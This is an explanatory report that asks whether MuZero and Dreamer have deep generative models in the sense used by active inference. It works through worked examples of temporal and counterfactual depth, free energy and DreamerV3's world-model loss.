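# Do model-based reinforcement learners such as MuZero and Dreamer have deep generative models?

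## What do "world model" and "generative model" mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Some of these programs also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to predict where an action would lead. Google DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a superhuman level by searching through futures that its learned model predicts. The model predicts rewards and promising moves, but not what the next board or screen will look like. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns to predict its observations, and it trains its behaviour on sequences that its model generates.

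Active inference comes from neuroscience. It treats perception and action as two ways of keeping an organism's sensations predictable, and it also gives a central place to a model of the world. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston (2018) proposed that mind begins where this model becomes deep, meaning that it covers the future and the different actions the organism could take there. Friston counts a virus's adaptive responses to its surroundings as a kind of inference, but a virus, unlike a vegan, has no model of what would follow from one action or another. On this view, a conscious creature can "simulate multiple futures, under different actions" and pick among them. Friston grants that the usefulness of this proposal remains to be seen. Simulating futures in this way sounds a good deal like what MuZero and Dreamer do, which raises the question of whether they have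 deep generative models in Friston's sense.

### A corridor with one reward

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length technical overview of the field, describes a toy problem that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Five cells form a column. The program (the agent) starts in one of the three inner cells, which we can label A, B and C from top to bottom, and it can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

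The agent's position is the *state*, up and down are the *actions*, and the 1 is a *reward*. An *observation* is whatever reaches the agent's sensors. In the corridor, the observation identifies the state because the agent can see which cell it is in. In other environments, it may not. In Murphy's example, a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, so an agent that has to act on it needs an internal estimate of where it is, based on its past observations and actions.

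A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always move down" is a policy for the corridor. (Active inference uses the same word for a course of action extended over time, such as "down, down, down".) To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

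G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent starting in cell A collects the reward on its third move, so with γ = 0.9 the return for going straight down is 0.9² = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from B and 1 from C. These three numbers make up the policy's *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows the policy from there on.

The discount factor γ affects which way an agent in B prefers to go. If γ is 0, only the last step, down from C, has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. If γ is 1, it still has no preference, since going up to A and coming back eventually earns the same reward. If γ is 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³, or about 0.73, so moving down is better. Murphy also interprets γ as a horizon. If γ = 1 − 1/T, the agent in effect expects to last about T steps, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

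### Learning with and without a model

An agent can learn good values without learning how the corridor works. Suppose it starts with a value of 0 for every cell. After each move, it shifts the value of the cell it left halfway towards a target, which is the reward it received plus 0.9 times the value of the cell it reached. The first time it steps from C into the paying exit, C's value goes from 0 to 0.5. The next time it moves from B to C, B's value rises to 0.225. With repetition, the values spread back up the corridor. This is temporal-difference learning. It is *model-free* because nothing in the agent represents what comes next, although its values reflect future rewards. Cell B can have the value 0.9 even if the agent has no means of predicting that C lies below it.

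A *model-based* agent also learns how its environment works. For the corridor, a lookup table is enough, with entries such as "in B, down leads to C and gives a reward of 0". Once the table is filled in, an agent in A can use it to predict that going down three times earns a return of 0.81, while going up ends the episode with a return of 0. Each such sequence of predicted steps, run under chosen actions and without new observations, is a *rollout*. MuZero uses rollouts when choosing an action, which is called decision-time planning. Dreamer uses them during training to improve a policy that afterwards acts without them, which is called background planning.

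Learning with a model can reduce the number of interactions an agent needs with its environment. Model-free methods may need a very large number before they find a good policy, which is a serious problem if each interaction takes time on a real robot. But the model will be wrong in places. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *World Models* that long rollouts can drift away from the real environment, and that a policy trained on them can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

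Lookup tables stop working once the input is a stream of images. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work did much to revive the idea of a learned model of the world, trained one neural network to compress frames of 64 by 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers, and another to predict how those vectors change over time. Such a vector is a *latent state*, a learned model's internal representation of the situation. Nobody specifies what each number should mean. Rollouts can then run from one latent state to the next without producing any images.

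The term "world model" is used loosely for all of this. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives; researchers still disagree about what such a model has to contain. Within model-based reinforcement learning, Zidan and colleagues observe, the term often means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Elsewhere people use it for general-purpose simulators. In their own account, a world model's predictions must depend on the agent's actions, the model must be able to run for many steps on its own output, and something downstream must use the result to make decisions. The model doesn't have to be a full copy of the environment, and the decoder, which turns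 latent states back into observations, is optional.

In the sense needed to compare MuZero with Dreamer, a world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions, in whatever terms its designers trained it to predict.

### What makes a model generative

"Generative model" has a tighter definition. In the glossary to his 2018 paper Friston defines it as a probabilistic model made up of a likelihood and prior beliefs, which together specify how hidden causes produce sensory data. "Belief" here is a technical word for a probability distribution, and implies no conviction on anybody's part. With o for an observation and s for its hidden cause, the definition comes to

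p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

The prior p(s) is the probability of each hidden state before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(o | s) is the probability of an observation given that state. The model is "generative" because one can use it to generate artificial data, by drawing a state from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood given that state.

Suppose the corridor is now dark, so the agent can't see which cell it is in. Its only sensor detects a lamp near the bottom exit and fires with probability 0.9 in C and 0.1 in each of A and B. The agent has no idea where it is, so its prior is one third for each cell. The sensor fires. The joint probability of firing and being in C is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and for A and B it is about 0.033 each. These add up to 0.367, which is p(o), the total probability the model gave to this observation. Statisticians call it the *evidence* for the model.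 Dividing 0.3 by 0.367 gives the *posterior*, the agent's belief after the observation, which puts it in C with probability 0.82.

Time and action enter through the prior. Where the agent is now depends on where it was and what it did, so a model of three successive moments looks like this:

p(o₁, o₂, o₃, s₁, s₂, s₃ | a₁, a₂) = p(s₁) p(o₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) p(o₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) p(o₃ | s₃)

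The factors p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) and p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) are the transition probabilities that the lookup table held. Murphy writes world models with latent variables in essentially this form, with extra factors for the rewards and for the policy that picks the actions.

In the corridor, working out the posterior takes one line of arithmetic. With images and thousands of time steps the sum over all possible hidden states becomes hopeless, and both engineers and neuroscientists fall back on an *approximate posterior*, q(s | o), a simpler distribution that they adjust until it comes close to the true one. In machine learning an encoder network typically produces it straight from the observation. The measure of how well the approximation is doing is the *variational free energy*:

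F = E_q[ ln q(s | o) − ln p(o, s) ] = KL[ q(s | o) ‖ p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

- E_q is an average over hidden states, weighted by the approximate posterior.
- ln q(s | o) is the log of the probability that the approximate posterior gives to a state.
- ln p(o, s) is the log of the probability that the generative model gives to that state and the observation together.
- KL[ q ‖ p ], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the approximate and the exact posterior; it is never negative, and it is zero only when they match.
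- −ln p(o) is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

The divergence cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. This makes −F a lower bound on the log evidence, and machine-learning papers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. In the corridor example, suppose the sensor has fired but the agent's approximate posterior q still gives each cell a probability of one third. The surprise is −ln 0.367 = 1.00, the divergence from the exact posterior is 0.57, and F is 1.57. If q shifts to the exact posterior, F falls to 1.00, its minimum for this model and reading. To lower F further, the agent would have to change the model so that it predicts firing better, or go somewhere with less surprising readings. In active inference, perception adjusts q, learning changes the model, and action changes the sensations.

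One can also write the free energy as

F = KL[ q(s | o) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]

where the first term is the distance that the data have moved the belief from the prior, and the second is the failure of the believed causes to account for the observation. The training objective for Dreamer's world model has roughly this shape. That shared formula is one reason why the comparison with active inference is more than a play on words.

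Some models are both world models and generative models, but others are only one of the two. The lamp sensor with its three cells is a generative model, but it isn't a world model because it has no actions. The lookup table for the corridor is a world model, but it has no likelihood for observations, so it isn't generative in Friston's sense. Engineers also use "generative" somewhat loosely. Murphy reserves "generative world model" for models trained to predict the whole observation, and contrasts them with models that predict only rewards, values or latent states, but concedes that many of the latter still return probability distributions and are generative in a weaker, lossy way. Whether MuZero counts as generative is disputed for this reason.

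### Two meanings of "deep"

In machine learning, "deep" refers to neural networks with many layers. A deep generative model is a generative model that uses such networks for its likelihood, and usually for its prior and encoder. The word "deep" describes how the model is built and does not indicate what it models.

Friston calls a model "thick or deep" when it extends over time, with beliefs about the past and the future as well as the present. He argues that inferring the consequences of one's actions requires such a model, since consequences come after actions. A model that extends further into the future also covers more alternatives, because the number of possible outcomes grows with each step. Friston also means that the model is hierarchical, with upper levels that change slowly and supply priors for the faster levels below. This is closer to the engineer's picture of stacked layers,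 but a network layer is a step in a computation and needn't represent a hidden cause. A network with fifty layers can implement a model with a single level of causes.

The network that Ha and Schmidhuber used to compress video frames is deep in the engineer's sense. It is a variational autoencoder, a standard deep generative model, and training it amounts to minimising free energy. But by itself it handles one frame at a time, so it does not represent actions or how events unfold over time. A network that predicts how a video clip continues has depth in time, but without an agent's actions as input, it cannot predict how events would differ if the agent acted differently.

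The dark corridor is the opposite case. An agent with a table of transition probabilities and a table for the lamp sensor can work out, for all eight sequences of three moves, where it would probably be and how likely the sensor would be to fire. From B, for instance, the probability of a signal is 0.9 after one step down and 0.1 after one step up. If the agent chose its moves by comparing such predictions, it would have a generative model with depth in time and over alternatives, even though the model consists of two small tables and no neural network.

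## When does active inference call a generative model deep?

The agent in the dark corridor can work out, for each of its eight sequences of three moves, where it would end up and what its sensor would do. Many systems that active inference describes as having a generative model cannot do this. The theory applies the term to bacteria as well as people, and its proponents reserve words such as "deep", "thick" and "counterfactual" for models with further abilities. Three papers explain these abilities, one through an argument about time, one through definitions of behaviour, and one through three imaginary creatures.

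### Consequences come after actions

Friston starts from the general premise that living things keep returning to a limited set of states. He contrasts a drop of oil in water, which one can still measure three minutes later, with a drop of ink, which has dispersed by then. A system that lasts tends to move towards the states in which it is usually found, which are by definition unsurprising. He describes this as a form of inference in which the system, even if it is a virus, gathers evidence for its own existence.

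A system can keep surprise low in the present without a model of the future, but it needs one to infer the results of its actions. That model must also cover the past, since the present lies somewhere within the period it covers. Friston says such a system will choose the action with the least expected surprise. Expected surprise is uncertainty, so the system will sometimes act to find things out, as when someone turns on the lights in a dark room. He calls systems with models of this kind agents.

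Friston's virus and vegan differ in how long they take to return to the same state. Friston drinks a latte in the park outside his office each morning and attends midnight mass each Christmas, while a virus is unlikely to live for a year. The vegan also has more possible futures to choose between than the virus, much as the corridor's eight sequences of three moves become 1,024 when the agent looks ten moves ahead. An agent can follow only one of these futures, so it has to select one, and that selection happens inside the agent.

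Friston argues that agents pick the least surprising action because systems that did otherwise could not go on existing. At most, this shows that the surviving systems behave as though they had weighed future surprise. In a stable environment, inherited reflexes could produce the same behaviour without any weighing. The claim that inferring consequences requires a model of the future is much safer, but it is close to being true by definition.

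### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

In 2022 a research group reported that neurons grown in a dish had learned to move a paddle and play the video game Pong, and described the behaviour as sentient. Some scientists objected to the word. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, responded with definitions that depend on what a system's model predicts:

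- Reactive behaviour is a reflex, or the holding of a set point, with no anticipation of what the system will sense as a result of acting.
- Sentient behaviour follows from planning. The system has beliefs about what it would sense in future under each policy, and those beliefs determine which policy it adopts.
- Intentional behaviour is sentient behaviour directed at a particular goal state, which may be many steps away.

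By these definitions, a thermostat is reactive, insects may be sentient, and mammals may be intentional. These terms are technical, and the paper leaves open whether felt experience could ever be treated the same way.

The paper's standard example of reactive behaviour is Q-learning, a model-free method that stores one value for every combination of state and action. In the corridor, an agent in B would compare the stored values of going down (0.9) and going up (about 0.73) and choose the action with the higher value, without predicting what either would lead to.

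Intentional behaviour relies on backward induction, working back from the goal to the present. In the corridor, the rewarded exit is one move from C, two from B and three from A. An agent that knows this can penalise any move that puts the exit out of reach, such as going up from A. It then needs to look only a few steps ahead, because the penalties rule out the dead ends. The goal here is a hidden state (being at the exit) rather than a particular sensation, so the agent needs beliefs about the causes of its sensations as well as about the sensations.

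Friston and colleagues also make the strong claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. They support this in their glossary with Q-learning, which has no model, and KL control, a planning method in which the agent picks actions that bring the states it anticipates close to the states it prefers. The glossary gives no example of a reinforcement learner that learns a model and plans with it. They describe the KL control agent as having no uncertainty about its current state, which seems to be why they class it as reactive even though it looks ahead. That does not fit well with defining reactive behaviour by its lack of anticipation.

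### Three creatures

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) design three creatures, each with a richer generative model than the last, to explore where cognition begins in nature.

The simplest creature is loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*. It has two policies, to keep swimming in the same direction ("run") or to turn at random and set off again ("tumble"). Its model contains a fixed expectation that it will be among nutrients. If its latest sample of its surroundings is closer to that expectation than the one before, the creature is probably swimming towards food, and it runs. If the sample is further from the expectation, it tumbles. This takes little computation and works well enough. But the creature may abandon a rich patch because of one noisy reading, and it can't remember where it has been. It chooses between its policies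 based on its present error, without predicting where either would take it.

Corcoran and colleagues next consider a creature with a body clock, whose surroundings grow cold and thick at night, so that swimming takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra effort as a sign that it is in a bad place, and tumbles more. Over time, a second, slowly changing level of its model comes to associate one phase of the clock with high energy use, whatever the creature does. The creature can then save its energy-intensive chemistry for the warm hours and wind down before the cold usually arrives, even on a mild evening. They call this *parametric depth*, meaning that slower levels of the model set the context for faster ones. It gives the creature expectations about the future, but these adjust slowly, so the creature would behave badly for some time after a sudden move from a European winter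 to an Australasian summer. It also can't predict what would happen if it did something else.

The third creature also has *temporal depth*. It can simulate what it would sense if it followed different policies, and how each policy would turn out in different circumstances. For example, if strong sunlight dries up the nutrient patches, the creature can predict the results of tumbling in sun and in shade, judge which condition is closer to its actual one, and decide whether a tumble is worth the risk. If it can't tell which condition it is in, it can act to find out. It can also keep a second policy in reserve in case the first isn't possible.

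This creature chooses between policies by comparing their *expected free energy*, which combines how far the expected outcomes are from its preferences with how much uncertainty would remain. Corcoran and colleagues distinguish this from the variational free energy of the previous section, which concerns past and present observations and which even the simplest creature can be said to minimise. They illustrate the difference with a hungry person who shops and cooks when a takeaway would end the hunger sooner. The person accepts more error now because the slower policy is better in the long run.

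In the paper's terms, the third creature gains detachment from the present. The second creature's body clock already gives it some detachment, since its expectations can override what its sensors report on a given morning. But its model changes only as its stream of sensation does. The third can run its model on situations it isn't in. The paper draws the boundary of cognition between these two creatures. It grants that simulating takes time and energy, and that an animal in a stable environment may do better to turn a well-tested plan into a habit.

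### Four conditions

The three papers share four conditions for calling a generative model deep. None of them presents the conditions as a list, and the labels are this report's.

- The observation condition: the model says what the agent would sense, not only what it would earn.
- The future condition: the model predicts the consequences of actions over several steps.
- The alternatives condition: the model represents the consequences of more than one possible course of action.
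- The selection condition: the agent chooses its action by comparing those predicted consequences.

| | Observation | Future | Alternatives | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friston | Yes, through his definition of a generative model | Yes | Yes, multiple futures under different actions | Yes, of the least surprising outcome |
| Friston and colleagues, sentient behaviour | Yes, explicitly | Yes, but the number of steps is left open | Yes, beliefs for each policy | Yes |
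| Friston and colleagues, intentional behaviour | Yes, together with beliefs about hidden causes | Yes, with a goal that may be many steps away | Yes | Yes, limited by the goal |
| Corcoran and colleagues, third creature | Yes, the states the organism would sense | Yes | Yes, across policies and possible circumstances | Yes, by expected free energy |

A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. A weather model predicts observations many steps ahead but has no actions to vary. The creature with the body clock anticipates the night but doesn't represent different ways of spending it. A daydreamer who pictures several futures but then acts out of habit meets every condition except selection.

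The future condition is a matter of degree, and the papers give no minimum number of steps. Friston and colleagues' score for sentient behaviour uses only the next observation, so an agent that compares what it would sense one move ahead seems to qualify. Friston's discussion of thickness, which mentions mornings and Christmases, suggests a much longer horizon. It is therefore more useful to ask how deep a model is than whether it is deep.

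The observation condition follows from the aim of keeping sensations predictable. That aim helps explain why active inference's own models predict observations, but it doesn't show that a model predicting something else, over many steps and many alternatives, would be shallow.

### Levels that run at different speeds

Some of the literature requires more. Friston writes that a deep generative model will usually have a hierarchy of slow and fast levels, citing *Deep temporal models and active inference*, his 2017 paper with Rosch, Parr and others. That paper defines the separation exactly, with a lower level of the model changing state more times than the level above it.

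To see this in the corridor example, suppose the agent lives in a building with many dark corridors, some with the lamp near the bottom exit and others with the lamp at the top. An upper level of the model holds a belief about which corridor the agent is in, and a lower level holds a belief about which cell. The corridor changes only when the agent goes through a door, while the cell changes with every move. The upper belief determines which sensor table the lower level uses, and a run of unexpected signals at the lower level is evidence that the agent is wrong about which corridor it is in. A one-level model of the same building would need a separate state for every cell in every corridor.

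Such a hierarchy makes long plans easier, because an agent can plan over corridors first and cells later, but having one is different from looking ahead. The original dark corridor meets all four conditions with only one level, while the creature with the body clock has two levels and fails the alternatives condition. Friston's word "usually" also suggests that the hierarchy isn't part of the definition, and the definition of sentient behaviour doesn't mention it. Corcoran and colleagues build their third creature on top of the second, so it has both sorts of depth, but what they credit to cognition comes from its temporal depth. Separate timescales are best treated as a stronger, optional requirement, since an agent's model can be deep in time without them.

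### Three senses of "counterfactual"

In ordinary philosophical use, a counterfactual concerns what would be the case if something were different. Researchers who apply the word to generative models do not all mean the same thing by it.

Friston's counterfactuals are the possible future consequences of actions that the agent might still take, so a model with counterfactual depth always has temporal depth too. He contrasts this with the usage of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who ties counterfactual richness to the experience of objects as real things in the world. On Seth's approach, seeing a cup as a solid object involves a model of how the view would change if one leaned to the left or picked the cup up, whether or not one ever does so. Friston suggests that Seth may also have in mind rival hypotheses about the present state of affairs, which involve no future. In the dark corridor, for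 example, an agent whose sensor has just fired is probably in C, but it could still be in A or B.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematics of cause and effect, reserves the word "counterfactual" for a third kind of question, about what would have happened if things had gone differently, given what did happen. To answer one, the reasoner uses the actual outcome to update its beliefs about the circumstances, changes the action, and then predicts the result with the updated beliefs.

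A small calculation in the dark corridor shows the difference between Pearl's sense and Friston's. The agent gives each of the three inner cells a probability of one third of being its location. Before it moves, it can ask how likely it is to earn the reward by going down. Only C is next to the rewarded exit, so the answer is 1/3. Suppose it goes up instead, and the episode continues. Going up from A would have ended the episode, so the agent must have started in B or C, with a probability of one half each. (It is now in A or B, where the sensor is equally quiet, so a silent sensor wouldn't change this.) If the agent now asks how likely it is that going down would have earned the reward, the answer is 1/2. The answer about the past differs from the earlier prediction because the agent's move gave it information about where it started.

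Corcoran and colleagues use "counterfactual" more widely than Friston does. They draw on the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analyze a counterfactual by considering a possible world where its supposition holds. They also include an agent that looks back at a bad decision and considers how another might have turned out, which is close to Pearl's question. The four conditions need only Friston's sense, so an agent that compares the futures open to it meets the alternatives condition even if it never reconsiders a past choice.

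### Having a model and being describable by one

We can write a generative model for a thermostat set to 20 degrees by giving the room's temperature a probability distribution that peaks at 20. A reading of 17 is surprising under this model, and switching on the boiler makes later readings less surprising. The model fits the thermostat's behaviour, but nothing in the device corresponds to the distribution.

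Corcoran and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote. They say that being able to describe a system as minimising free energy does not guarantee that the system carries out any such computation. They regard it as an open question whether the free energy principle is a useful way of describing adaptive behaviour or a claim about what goes on inside organisms. Friston and colleagues are often similarly guarded, writing that under the principle a system's internal states will "look as if" they track what is outside.

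Philosophers disagree about whether the organism itself has the model. Realists hold that an organism's internal states really encode probabilities, which the organism updates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Jakob Hohwy, the third author of the paper on the three creatures, is a realist. Instrumentalists hold that the model belongs to the scientist, who uses it to predict what the organism will do. Others take positions in between. A fish's body fits the way water flows, so in a sense we can read expectations about water from its shape, but that is very different from a system that stores predictions and compares them.

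The dispute matters a great deal for bacteria, because biologists have to infer mechanism from behaviour, but less for computer programs. A program's designers know whether it contains a component that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction, and whether anything uses that prediction. One can also test for a model by changing it. Suppose someone swaps the rewards at the two ends of the corridor. For an agent that plans with the lookup table, only two entries need editing, the reward for going down from C and the reward for going up from A. If the agent is in C, it will then turn round on its next move. An agent that has learned only values has no such entries, so it will keep moving down until enough unrewarded episodes have lowered the old values.

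On the realist reading, the four conditions concern what a system computes. On the instrumentalist reading, almost anything that behaves well could meet them, so they would no longer separate the virus from the vegan. Friston needs that distinction to be real, so the stricter, realist reading should apply to artificial agents.

### A thermostat and a chess program

An ordinary thermostat fails every condition. It compares the current reading with a set point, which is reactive behaviour as Friston and colleagues define it. A thermostat with a timer, which turns the heating on at six so that the house is warm by seven, is closer to the creature with the body clock. It acts ahead of the need, but it follows a schedule that someone set and doesn't compare alternatives.

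Engineers also build heating controllers that contain a small model of the house. Such a controller takes the night's forecast, predicts its own temperature readings over several hours for each of several possible starting times, and picks the cheapest starting time that gets the house warm in time. It meets all four conditions. Anyone who finds this absurd must either add a condition or accept that the criterion measures something fairly modest. Corcoran and colleagues would probably accept the modest reading, at least in part, since they describe their criterion as a formal one that many kinds of system could meet, some in a very impoverished way.

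A traditional chess program is harder to classify. It uses the rules of the game to generate the legal moves from the current position and the replies to each, and continues to some depth before scoring the resulting positions. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which gives 400 positions after one move each. The program then plays the move that leads to the best outcome it can force. It plainly meets the future, alternatives and selection conditions, and does so far more thoroughly than most animals.

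The observation condition is the difficult one. The program observes only board positions, and it predicts complete board positions, so in one sense it predicts every observation in full. But the state and the observation are the same thing, so nothing is hidden and the likelihood is trivial. The program also assigns no probabilities to its opponent's moves and instead assumes the best reply. It has a world model, which its programmers wrote and it did not learn, but this is a generative model only in a degenerate sense. The part of active inference that concerns finding things out doesn't apply either, because looking at the board again would give the program no new information.

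How one classifies the program depends on which part of the theory one takes as central. It isn't reactive by the definition of reactive behaviour, since it anticipates what it will observe, but it might be by the example of KL control, where the agent is sure of its current state. It has a thick model with a vast number of alternatives by Friston's argument about time. It meets the four conditions if they are read literally. If one adds that the model must deal with uncertainty about hidden causes, it fails, however far ahead it looks.

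### Is the bar too high?

Some critics think the counterfactual criterion excludes too much. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, a later article, presents the dispute as a choice between counterfactuals and allostasis, and notes that both sides start from active inference and the free energy principle. Allostasis is regulation before a need arises, such as drinking before a desert walk instead of waiting until you are thirsty, whereas homeostasis corrects a disturbance after it occurs. The critics hold that allostasis is enough for cognition, and that requiring a system to imagine alternatives over-intellectualises cognition.

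Their best evidence comes from organisms without nervous systems. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria first become warmer and then lose their oxygen. Tagkopoulos and colleagues showed in 2008 that a rise from 25 to 37 degrees is enough to make the bacteria start shutting down the chemistry that depends on oxygen, while oxygen is still plentiful. They then bred bacteria in an environment where more oxygen followed the warmth, and over the generations the response disappeared, so it was a learned expectation of some kind rather than a fixed constraint of the chemistry. In the same year Saigusa and colleagues exposed a slime mould to dry air at hourly intervals. It slowed down each time, and after three episodes it also slowed when the next was due, although the air had stayed moist.

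These results show that anticipation is far more widespread than brains, but not that a bacterium or a slime mould represents two courses of action and compares them. In both cases one cue, or one rhythm, leads to one response, as in the creature with the body clock. The critics go further and say that such organisms select actions that minimise expected free energy, because the response uses resources now and brings a benefit later. A bacterium whose lineage has acquired a good response will behave as if it had weighed the two, so the claim again depends on whether one requires the computation or only behaviour that fits the description.

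Corcoran and colleagues anticipated much of this. They would accept *E. coli* as a cognitive agent if experiments found that it actively seeks information to settle an ambiguity and so plan where to swim next, but not if simpler learning explains its behaviour. They also concede that they may be wrong, and that cognition may shade gradually into simpler forms of control, with no boundary where counterfactuals come in.

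This disagreement is mostly about which systems to call cognitive. Someone who calls the slime mould cognitive can still agree that its model is shallow, in that it covers only one future. So even if the critics are right, that would make the standard for cognition less strict, but the four conditions would still describe depth much as before.

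## How does Dreamer learn its model and imagine with it?

Whether Dreamer's model is deep depends on what it predicts and when the agent runs it. The first Dreamer agent handled only continuous control, such as moving the joints of simulated robots, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. The third, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and Nature published a revised version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). Below, "Dreamer" means DreamerV3.

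Dreamer consists of three neural networks that learn at the same time: the world model, the *critic*, which estimates the expected return from a state, and the *actor*, which is the policy. As the agent plays, it stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer that holds up to five million steps. Training repeatedly draws 64-step sequences from this buffer.

### The recurrent state-space model

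The world model is a *recurrent state-space model* with six parts, listed below. The list uses o for an observation, as in the earlier formulas, although the papers use x. The sign ~ means the model draws the value on the left at random from the distribution on the right, and a hat marks a prediction.

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
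- Decoder: ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The *recurrent state* hₜ is the model's memory, a vector of 8,192 numbers in the default size. At every step, the sequence model updates it deterministically from the previous latent state and the last action.

The other part, zₜ, is random. It is a set of categorical variables, each like a die with 64 faces in the default model size. A network outputs a probability for every face, and the model then samples one face for each variable. The latent state is the pair (hₜ, zₜ), where hₜ carries memory from step to step and zₜ can represent several possible outcomes.

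Suppose Dreamer is learning the dark corridor, and a three-sided die has come to represent the three cells. (In a real Dreamer, nobody assigns meanings to the faces.) The agent has just moved, and the sequence model has updated h to include the move. Before any new reading arrives, the dynamics predictor gives a probability for each cell, say one third each. The lamp sensor then fires. The encoder receives both h and the reading and gives new probabilities, and the one for C should be close to 0.82. From h and a roll of the die, the decoder predicts whether the sensor fires, the reward predictor predicts the reward, and the continuation predictor gives the probability that the episode continues.

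These parts match the definition of a generative model. The dynamics predictor is the prior, the decoder is the likelihood, and the encoder is the approximate posterior. The prior depends on h, which summarises everything the agent has observed and done so far in the sequence, whereas the transition probabilities p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) in the three-step corridor model depended only on the previous state and action.

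### The loss and the free energy

Training the world model means adjusting its networks to reduce a number, the *loss*. At each step of a stored sequence, Dreamer's loss is

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

with

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

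- L_pred, the prediction loss, is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual observation, reward or continuation flag (1 if the episode went on, 0 if it ended).
- L_dyn, the dynamics loss, trains the prior to anticipate what the encoder will output.
- L_rep, the representation loss, trains the encoder to produce outputs that the prior can anticipate.
- sg is the *stop-gradient* operator. It makes training treat whatever is inside the brackets as a fixed number, so only the other distribution moves.

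The standard objective for latent world models is a prediction error plus a KL divergence. The survey *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) shows that this objective is the variational free energy. Dreamer's loss is a modified version of that objective.

| Part of the free energy | Dreamer's counterpart | What Dreamer changes |
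|---|---|---|
| Failure to account for the observation | Prediction loss | Adds the reward and the continuation flag |
| KL divergence, as it acts on the prior | Dynamics loss | No training signal below 1 nat |
| KL divergence, as it acts on the posterior | Representation loss | A tenth of the weight, and no training signal below 1 nat |

Adding the reward and the flag to the prediction loss is harmless from the standpoint of active inference, since both can be counted as observations. The other changes affect what the model learns.

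In the dark corridor example, when the sensor fires and the posterior is exact, the KL divergence and the prediction error are each 0.50, which add up to the free energy of 1.00 calculated earlier. Dreamer's loss for the same step, leaving out reward and continuation, is 0.50 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.60, because the max operation raises each of the two KL terms from 0.50 to 1 before they are weighted by 1 and 0.1. Researchers call this allowance *free bits*, and its threshold is 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

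Free bits guard against a latent code that is easy to predict only because it contains no information about the input. When the KL divergence is below 1 nat, neither KL term produces a training signal, and learning concentrates on prediction. The drawback is that training does not refine a prior that is already within 1 nat of the encoder's output, which matters because imagination samples from the prior.

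A KL divergence can shrink because the prior moves towards the posterior or because the posterior moves towards the prior, and the free energy weights both equally. Dreamer's weights of 1 and 0.1 make the pull on the prior ten times stronger than the pull on the encoder, which produces the posterior. The weak penalty on the encoder for departing from the prior can encourage it to become overconfident.

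In the corridor, suppose the likelihoods and the prior stay as they are. After a signal, Bayes' rule gives C a probability of 0.82, but the encoder output that minimises a prediction error plus a tenth of the KL divergence puts almost all its probability on C. (Dreamer mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the encoder and the dynamics predictor, so neither can become completely certain.) In this toy case, the random part of the latent state would come close to recording the latest sensor reading instead of how probable each cell is. Any lasting uncertainty about the cell would have to appear in the prior.

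Hafner and colleagues tuned these settings by experiment. The first version of the paper gave the dynamics loss a weight of 0.5, and later versions doubled it. Earlier world models needed different weights for different kinds of scene. Three-dimensional scenes contain a lot of detail that doesn't matter for control, so it helps to push the model strongly towards predictable codes. In simple games a few pixels can decide the outcome, and the same push would remove them from the codes. Free bits combined with a small representation loss let one configuration work for both. When Hafner and colleagues removed their stabilising techniques one at a time, they found that free bits and the unequal weights contributed the most on average, so these departures from free energy are a large part of why the agent works.

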